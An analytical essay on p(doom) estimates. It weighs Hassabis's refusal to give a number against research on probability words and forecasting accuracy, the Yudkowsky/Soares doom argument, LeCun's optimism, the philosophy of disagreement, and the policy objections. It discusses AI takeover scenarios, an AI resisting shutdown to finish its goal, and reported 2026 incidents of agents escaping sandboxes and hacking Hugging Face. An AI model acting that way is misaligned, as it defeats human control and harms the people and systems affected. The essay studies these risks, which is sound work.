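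People who refuse to give a number go by intuition rather than picking one at random, and Alexander accepts that intuition is the real alternative. His main example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 80/1,030, or 7.8%, chance of having cancer. Most doctors guess about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten how common the cancer is and guesses 3%, three times the true rate, would get about 20% from the same calculation, which is wrong but much closer than her colleagues' intuition.

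This argument for made-up numbers is good in medicine but weaker for p(doom). The doctor guesses one input and has solid data for the other two, which limits the error in the result. Someone estimating the risk from AI has to guess nearly every input, and the errors can multiply. Alexander also warns about getting "Pascal's Mugged", where a stranger promises something so valuable that even a tiny made-up probability of receiving it seems to justify handing over everything you own. People are better at refusing such offers when they rely on intuition than when they rely on arithmetic. Because the stakes in extinction are about as large as possible, the warning applies to AI risk more than to almost anything else. He recommends doing the calculation and consulting intuition as well, because they tend to go wrong in different ways.

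In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI was about one in ten over the next hundred years. In an interview that year, he explained this as roughly a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Ord knew that such figures can look more objective than they are, but he gave them because readers would otherwise have to guess what he meant by words like "small" or "grave". He asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude, since each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

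Ord's numbers are still useful despite that much uncertainty. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI, and the chance from asteroids and comets at one in a million. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous as nuclear war. Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" fits all three risks equally well, so it can't help anyone decide which deserves the most attention. "Non-negligible" probably rules out asteroids and comets, but it doesn't distinguish AI from nuclear war.

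### The people who give a figure now

Several prominent researchers have accepted the invitation, though their figures need careful labels:

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years | December 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI takes over from humans | None given | April 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 |
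| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | September 2026 |
| Alex Turner | About one in three | AI takeover | None given | September 2026 |
| Alex Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | October 2026 |

Turner used to be a research scientist at Hassabis's company. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he called his October figure an intuitive judgement from his experience in AI safety, not the output of a model. He gave it at a summit in India, where he called for a slowdown of the largest training runs, and he added that the outcome "depends on what we do next". His two figures are hard to reconcile. Extinction by AI within ten years is a much narrower event than an AI takeover at any time, at least if AI would have to take over to kill everyone. To believe both figures, he would have to think that almost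 any takeover will happen within the decade and leave no survivors. Perhaps he does think that, or perhaps he changed his mind in between. Or perhaps "one in three" is how he expresses serious alarm, which is what critics of p(doom) suspect of everyone who quotes one. His defenders can at least point out that nobody would have noticed the problem if he had said "a serious risk" both times.

Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but that he quotes 10% to 20% to take into account the opinions of other people he knows who think it is lower. Hassabis concludes from the same disagreement between experts that nobody should give a number, whereas Hinton treats his colleagues' views as evidence and moves his number towards theirs.

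Readers can also compare a number with other odds they know. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported Hubinger's estimate under a line that put it slightly below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. The joke is in poor taste, but it gives an American football fan a fair idea of how worried Hubinger is, and it couldn't have worked if the estimate had been "non-negligible".

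### How people understand words for probability

Ord's worry about words is well supported. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent describes how he discovered the problem in 1951. American intelligence agencies had just issued an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked over the text together without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

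Ten years later, a similar phrase misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good. The general who wrote the report had thought that people would understand "fair" as "not too good".

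Psychologists have since studied the problem with larger groups. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives fixed meanings to a list of probability phrases in its reports. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase.

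A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Without numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the range the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers reduced that only to 41%. The result for low probabilities matters most for AI risk. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. The researchers had reworded some sentences to fit the low-probability phrases, and at least one ended up with an awkward double negative, so plain sentences might have done better. The experiment was run in Illinois, but Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found the same pattern in a follow-up with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

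A lab head who privately thinks the risk is 5% but calls it "very unlikely" may therefore leave much of the public believing it is one in three, in which case stating the number would frighten people less.

Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also leave readers with different impressions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, participants took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "there is a small probability" to mean about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those given "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, against 43% of those given "a small probability". Participants were also about twice as likely to think a scientist disagreed with colleagues if the scientist said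 "unlikely". In a later experiment, a range of 10% to 33% had a similar effect to "a small probability". It drew attention to the chance that the event would happen, and readers assumed more agreement among scientists. So someone who picks a phrase with the right probability may still unintentionally steer the audience towards worry or reassurance.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts who avoid numbers often fear that a figure with a wide margin of error will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there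 was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, people who saw no mention of uncertainty rated their trust in the figure at 4.52. Those who saw the range rated it at 4.31, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while those who saw the sentence rated it at 3.51. Across all four experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure slightly, but the sentence reduced it more than three times as much. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people responsible for the figure. The researchers then repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the headline rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain without making them trust it less.

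Statisticians can measure current unemployment, so it isn't obvious that a forecast would fare as well. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this with two studies from the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some participants also saw a wide range, 10% to 34%, which slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. The second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found similar results for projections of future deaths. Saying only that a number was uncertain, without saying by how much, could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

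Hassabis does something close to that when he says the risk is real but nobody can quantify it. The comparison isn't exact, because everyone in these experiments saw at least one figure, and he offers none. The ranges were also far narrower than an honest range for p(doom) would be, and nobody knows how an audience would react to "somewhere between 1% and 50%". But the experiments give him little reason to think he protects his credibility by leaving the numbers out.

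### How much accuracy vague forecasts lose

The evidence so far concerns what listeners understand. It doesn't show whether the speaker's number contains any information about the world or whether, as Hassabis suspects, the extra precision is meaningless. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Then they made the forecasts vaguer and measured how much less accurate they became.

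They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where a lower score is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.1², or 0.01, if the event doesn't happen and 0.9², or 0.81, if it does. For events that happen one time in ten, that forecast scores 0.09 on average.

To imitate a phrase like "we judge that", which tells a reader only that something is more likely than not, the researchers divided the scale into two halves and moved every forecast to the middle of its half. The 10% forecast becomes 25%, and its average score worsens from 0.09 to 0.1125, a loss of a quarter. They did the same with three categories, to imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and with seven, to imitate a standard list of probability words. On average, the Brier scores got worse by these amounts:

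| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2% each year) | 562% | 236% | 40% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their original scores were very good, which makes a small absolute change a large percentage. On the median question, rounding to two categories made their scores 142% worse. But even the untrained amateurs lost accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts to two or three categories, so their more precise numbers contained useful information.

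The table also shows that seven categories kept nearly all of the information in the average person's forecasts. That supports Ord's request to trust only the order of magnitude. It also suggests that a forecaster using seven well-defined phrases could do almost as well as one using percentages, but Hassabis's "probably non-negligible" isn't part of any such set of phrases.

The results are less encouraging at the bottom of the scale, where many p(doom) estimates lie. The lowest of the seven categories covers everything up to 14%, so it treats 1% and 10% as the same forecast. Rounding to this category hurt superforecasters' accuracy. It made everyone else's forecasts a little worse on average but slightly better on the median question, and it improved them under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Ordinary forecasters seem unable to reliably tell a 2% risk from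 a 10% one, even on questions about next month's news.

### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis could accept all these results and still deny that they apply to extinction. The tournament's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, then found out whether they had been right and could learn from it. Friedman and colleagues found that people's numbers carried more detail if they had answered more questions or had taken an hour's training in probability, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. This suggests that useful precision comes at least partly from practice, which nobody gets at forecasting extinction. The researchers themselves point out that they can't draw conclusions from their data about forecasts over several years, and most p(doom) estimates cover a decade or more.

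Forecasters can put useful numbers on one-off events, but that doesn't answer the main objection to putting a number on extinction. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some writers respond to Mill and Keynes, who doubted that one-off events have probabilities at all, by pointing out that every forecast is about a unique event. Russia's 2012 presidential election happened only once, and forecasters in the tournament put useful numbers on events like it. But a forecaster could learn from earlier elections in Russia and other countries, then find out the result within months. With extinction, there are no similar cases to learn from, and nobody will ever score the forecasts.

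So the reply succeeds against the argument from accuracy. There is no good evidence that anyone's p(doom) contains the kind of detail that the tournament forecasts did, and the results for low probabilities are a reason to doubt it. But the reply doesn't weaken the argument from communication, which doesn't depend on the speaker being good at forecasting. Kent's colleagues may have known very little about Stalin's plans, but they would still have benefited from learning that one of them thought an attack four times as likely as another did.

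To resist that argument too, Hassabis would have to say that he has no definite belief to communicate. Even Kent accepted that the evidence sometimes supports no odds at all. He thought an analyst should then call the event "possible" and insisted on adding no adjective, because "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" suggest odds without committing the writer to any. Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" follows Kent's rule, since it means little more than "possible", but he added "probably non-negligible", which breaks the rule because it suggests odds without showing whether he meant one in 10,000 or one in three.

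## The view that the answer is already clear: near-certain doom or negligible risk

Hassabis took the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun to show that nobody knows how large the risk is. He overlooked the possibility that one side is right and can show it, which people at both ends of the debate take for granted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that doom is near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, takes the opposite view. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,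 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

### Predicting the end without predicting the path

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can foresee in detail how AI will develop, but they don't think this makes the outcome unpredictable. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they give the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill at chess, but can easily predict who will win.

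The book has other examples of what its authors term "easy calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a passage about an ice cube, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can calculate the path of each molecule. Another passage, which a reader copied into LessWrong's *IABIED misc discussion thread*, compares the prediction to saying that your next lottery ticket won't win.

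These examples support different parts of the argument. Stockfish supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted. The ice cube and the lottery ticket support the claim that what it wanted would not include a good future for people. Yudkowsky and Soares summarize their case in *Are you just pessimistic?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website. With the chess example added, it has four steps:

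1. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human, and at some point they will probably succeed.
2. Current methods give people very little ability to choose what such an AI will aim for.
3. It could aim for a great many things, and most of them would leave no place for people.
4. An AI that much smarter than people would get its way.

Soares explains the second step by saying that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the model itself is an enormous collection of numbers that the program adjusts until the outputs score well. Nobody picks those numbers, and researchers understand only some of what they do. Training also scores behaviour, not motives, so two models with different goals would get the same scores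 if they behaved identically during training.

For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient means to an end, so an AI that cared about something else would have no reason to keep them around, even if it hated no one. In the book's story of how people might die, an AI releases an apparently mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one possible route.

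Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a title should be full of evidence and isn't. The complaint is unfair to steps 3 and 4, since nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one. But it is reasonable about step 2, because people can already study how closely existing models match what their developers wanted.

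### How well developers can aim

An ice cube melts because its molecules have vastly more possible arrangements as water than as ice, and because heat jostles them more or less at random, so they end up in one of the common arrangements. The lottery draw is random too, but training is not, because developers choose the data and the rewards to push a model towards the goals they want, then test it and train it again. Similarly, you can infer very little about whether a good archer will hit the ten-ring from the fact that it covers only 1% of the target.

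A commenter in the LessWrong thread makes this objection. They accept that narrow targets are easier to miss but deny that this alone shows developers will miss. Another calls the mistake the "random potshot" fallacy because it treats every possible mind as equally likely to result.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can't reliably give a model the goals they intend, since they can see what it does but not what it is aiming for. They rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet it produced a species that likes sex but invented contraception. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a blogger's review, accepts that the comparison helps intuition but objects that the book mostly ignores how evolution differs from reinforcement learning (training by reward). One obvious difference is that evolution can't check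 what its products want, whereas developers can probe a model, reward particular behaviour and retrain it if they don't like what they find. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares may have left their real arguments on this point to the book's online supplement.

The case for near-certain doom is weakest on how often developers will fail to build the AI they intend. There is plenty of reason to expect failures, but the book's thesis requires developers to fail almost always. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that the thesis depends on questions that are still open. To be 95% sure of a conclusion that needs three independent premises to be true, a person has to be more than 98% sure of each, on average.

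Yudkowsky and Soares think this gets the burden of proof backwards. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. One writer could fill a book with stories in which this happens, and another with stories in which it doesn't, but nobody should conclude that the truth is somewhere in the middle. The prediction is too specific to come true unless something powerful is working to bring it about. They say the same of the idea that a superintelligence will produce a good future for people. In their view, survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. If it needs three, each with an even chance, people survive one time in eight.

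Both calculations are correct, and neither shows which outcome is the narrow one. The AI case also differs from the whale case because AI companies employ many people to make their systems do what humans want, while nobody is trying to bring about eight purple whales. The outcome therefore still depends on how good those people are at their work.

Quirk also objects that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of confidence people have in a law of nature. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book, answers that critics have misread its thesis. On this reading, the book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. The distinction is real but does little to help the defence, because saying flatly that everyone will die invites people to assume at least that much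 confidence.

Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom). On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and some people later traced the fashion for p(doom) to that post. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he replied that he had written about fighting for changes in log-odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. On a log-odds scale, every doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Someone can try to double the odds without saying what they are. A person can therefore refuse to give a number, as Hassabis does, and still be almost sure of the answer.

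### LeCun's case for a risk close to zero

LeCun is confident that the risk is negligible, even though he expects machines to match human intelligence. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. "We will still be their boss," he says, and he expects people to direct them as a professor directs doctoral students, some of whom are cleverer than the professor. He assumes that people will set these machines' goals.

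While he was head of AI at Meta, he argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with dominance. The Decoder reports his example that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. The people who climb hierarchies are the ones with an urge to dominate, and an AI would have no such urge unless somebody gave it one. Gowers's main argument in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 was similar: an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers now puts his arguments from that time in the bottom "layer" of the debate, among the first objections people think of, which have well-known replies.

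The usual reply is that an AI could seek control because control is useful, even if it doesn't want control for its own sake. Stockfish has no urge to dominate, but it will take your queen because that helps it win. A system that has to finish a project can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, whatever the project is.

LeCun would design the system so that it can't act on such reasons. He wants to replace today's language models with what he calls objective-driven AI, which would use a world model to predict the result of each possible action and search for a series of actions that leads to a given goal. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks guardrails built into the objectives would make these systems safe by construction. If one guardrail forbade resisting a shutdown, the system would discard every plan that involved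 resisting, however well it served the goal.

This would be a great improvement if it worked, but the world model would have to recognize everything that counts as resisting, including methods its designers never thought of. A powerful search is also good at finding plans that obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Nobody has yet built such a system with human-level abilities. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun said that until there is a "semi credible design", people who debate the safety of advanced AI are "discussing the sex of angels". If he is right, it is also too early to be sure that the design will be safe.

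His reassurance about existing models is harder to accept. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further on selected examples) so that they don't give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But he tells Manyika that fine-tuning covers only the common questions and leaves a "long tail" of others, on which a seemingly brilliant model suddenly produces nonsense. Fine-tuning for safety would seem to leave similar gaps.

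LeCun is also confident because he thinks engineers will have time to correct their mistakes. He has long compared AI to cars and aircraft, which became safe by "iterative refinement". He wrote that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between this technological revolution and earlier ones. In Seoul, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

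Aircraft became safe because the rest of the world survived each crash and investigators could study it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are keener than most people on nuclear power and genetic engineering. They make an exception for superintelligence because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build still more powerful technologies. With superintelligence, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

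In Seoul, LeCun replied that AI improves gradually and separately in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. If he is right, people should get warnings while the failures are still small. But he also said that AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, since AI research consists largely of writing software, and progress there could speed up progress everywhere else.

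People have already had some small failures to learn from. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later Bengio said that humanity was losing control of AI and named autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked and got out because their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

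LeCun thinks that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, yet their staff are among the people who would have to refine AI systems. He may be right that better engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but a risk that competent people could easily remove remains if the people in charge aren't competent.

LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree less directly than it appears. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a claim about superintelligence built with present methods, and LeCun thinks those methods won't produce superintelligence. He could accept much of Yudkowsky's argument and still put the risk close to zero, because he expects developers to have switched to a safer design by the time they build it. If so, they disagree partly about which technology will work, and people will learn the answer to that before they learn who was right about extinction.

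### What disagreement between experts shows

Yudkowsky and Soares can't be right if LeCun is, so at least one side is mistaken, but their disagreement doesn't show that both are or that nobody knows the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students, Janice and Danny, who are equally good at mathematics. When their homework answers differ, one of them is right 80% of the time (Janice in 40% of cases and Danny in 40%), and both are wrong the other 20%.

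Hassabis could fall back on the more modest claim that even if one student has the right answer, neither can tell which of them it is, so perhaps neither should be confident. Philosophers have debated this reasoning for two decades.

David Christensen thinks you should become less confident in your answer when someone equally competent disagrees. In his example, five friends split a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen argues that he should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He may discount his friend's answer if she has had too much wine, but not simply because it differs from his, since she could dismiss his for the same reason. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the Equal Weight View. In his version, you should ask how likely you would have thought each person was to be right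 if you had known only that they would disagree, and not what either would say.

On this view, the disagreement over AI should make both sides less confident if they are equally well placed to judge, but they can still assign a probability. If two equally reliable people give a claim probabilities of 70% and 30%, then under the Equal Weight View, both should adopt 50%. More extreme opinions are harder to combine. If one expert puts the chance of doom at 99% and another at 0.01%, the plain average is about 50%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 9%. Disagreement this wide is a good reason to avoid a precise figure.

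The Equal Weight View also doesn't imply that the truth lies in the middle, the idea Yudkowsky and Soares mocked with their whales. Christensen doesn't conclude that everyone owes $44. Likewise, someone torn between Yudkowsky and LeCun should think that superintelligence is probably either very dangerous or nearly harmless, without knowing which, rather than moderately dangerous.

Whether these experts are equally well placed to judge is disputed. Elga acknowledged that in complicated disputes such as the one over abortion, opponents disagree about so many connected questions that neither has reason to regard the other as equally reliable. LeCun and Yudkowsky fit that description, since they also disagree about whether present methods can lead to superintelligence and whether people can control an AI's goals.

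An outsider can look instead at the experts' interests, their records and what other experts think. LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and he told Axios that the heads of AI companies have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. But he chairs an AI company himself, and it is based on the view that today's dominant approach is a dead end. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, told Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the young people who resign in protest are naive and that many of them aren't really engineers. That description doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio. As Forlini notes, LeCun is the only one of the three Turing laureates who isn't deeply concerned. That counts against him, though three people are a very small sample and opinions can change quickly. In January 2026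 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution, but by September he was warning that humanity was losing control.

Thomas Kelly rejected the Equal Weight View in 2005. He argued that when a competent person believes something because of certain evidence, their belief shows that the evidence is good but isn't further evidence that the belief is true. Someone who weighs the evidence and then adds the other person's opinion counts the same evidence twice. On this view, LeCun can stay confident if his arguments are sound, however many of his colleagues disagree, and so can Yudkowsky if his are.

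The restaurant example makes this look too strong, because anyone whose friend got a different total would check the sum. Kelly later moved to a more moderate view, on which both other people's opinions and the original evidence count. On that view, a person who judged the evidence correctly need not revise their opinion as much as the person who got it wrong.

Members of the public can't easily judge the arguments, so they have good reason to be unsure when the experts they rely on are divided. Hassabis can judge the arguments himself, so on either of Kelly's views he can't conclude that nobody knows just because experts disagree, and has to explain why the arguments don't settle the matter. He could do that quite well, because Yudkowsky has to assume that developers will almost certainly fail to control what their systems aim for, LeCun has to assume that they will almost certainly succeed,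 and neither has strong enough evidence to be that confident.

But if Hassabis is unsure which of them is right, he can't also treat the risk as tiny. Suppose he gives Yudkowsky and Soares only a 5% chance of being right about superintelligence built with present methods, and thinks there is an even chance that someone will build it that way. The probability of extinction is then at least

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%,

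which is 500 times the one in 20,000 that his word "non-negligible" might imply. To get down to one in 20,000, he would have to be 99.99% sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

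## The view that such numbers should carry no weight in policy

The 2.5% estimate of extinction risk is the product of two guesses. Someone who only wants to know how worried to be may have to rely on guesses, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs better grounds before it imposes a policy on other people.

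Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor was his doctoral student when they wrote the essay. They think as little of p(doom) estimates as Hassabis does, but they oppose restrictions on AI development. They argue that nobody has yet given good grounds for any particular number. They don't deny that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't object to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, missed this point when he accused them in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) of misunderstanding "the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the theory of belief as probability.

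### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One way is to point to past cases, as insurers do. An insurer has to choose which past drivers to count, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons. None of these helps anyone judge whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

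They accept that this is a matter of degree. Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, still belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. They think extinction by AI is far less like any past event.

A forecaster can also reason from theory, and asteroids are their example of how well that can work. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. So people can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe if they understand the process that would cause it, but nobody understands AI that well. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI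 will need by assuming that it has to match the human brain, but even if they are right, their estimates don't help anyone work out whether people could control it.

If both methods fail, only the forecaster's judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count judgement as independent evidence, because they think a forecaster who appeals to it is still relying on past cases or theory without explaining how. They read the reasons that participants gave in a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and found speculation that anyone might offer. One example was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

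People who hold this view also argue that a careful forecaster must allow for the chance that their whole model is wrong, and that no model can provide that probability. They are right, but the same is true of asteroid forecasts, where it does little harm because scientists have good reason to trust the model.

The essay is also more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about the risk in either direction, but some has since begun to appear. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real computer systems, which gave some evidence of how reliably developers can keep their systems within limits. Nobody can turn such incidents into a probability of extinction, because the steps between them and extinction remain guesswork, but a forecaster who changes their estimate because of them is responding to evidence.

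### Whether a good track record would help

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's past accuracy is enough reason to trust an unexplained prediction about extinction, although people often trust other unexplained predictions for that reason. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would prepare for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly the better forecaster. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely worsens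 G's score. When a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, G's Brier score for it is 0.01², or 0.0001, instead of practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G.

That number is so large mainly because they have F and G forecast different events, so luck affects the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough under the same scoring rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. So it is possible to identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks, but only with hundreds of questions about rare events. The objection about aliens is stronger, because good judgement about ordinary rare events may not carry over to AI.

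Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also give forecasters a reason to overestimate. The logarithmic rule, for example, scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so someone who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty.

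They admit there are also reasons people might underestimate the risk, but they find these reasons less persuasive and leave them out. They justify this by saying that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for deciding whether to pass a law, but it doesn't help determine how large the risk is.

### What governments owe the people they restrict

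The burden of proof comes from a principle in liberal political philosophy that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecast has to justify it because people can't opt out of the resulting policy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restrictions on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restrictions would burden companies and researchers who rely on these models, and a government would have to explain to them why a speculative risk justified that burden. Citing a senior researcher's estimate of 10% would do little to explain it.

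John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with this principle, let governments rely on science as long as it wasn't controversial. The science of AI risk is very controversial, so his version seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor. But people who disagree about AI aren't divided in the way that people of different religions are. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they expect AI to improve at different speeds and disagree about whether people could recover from a failure.

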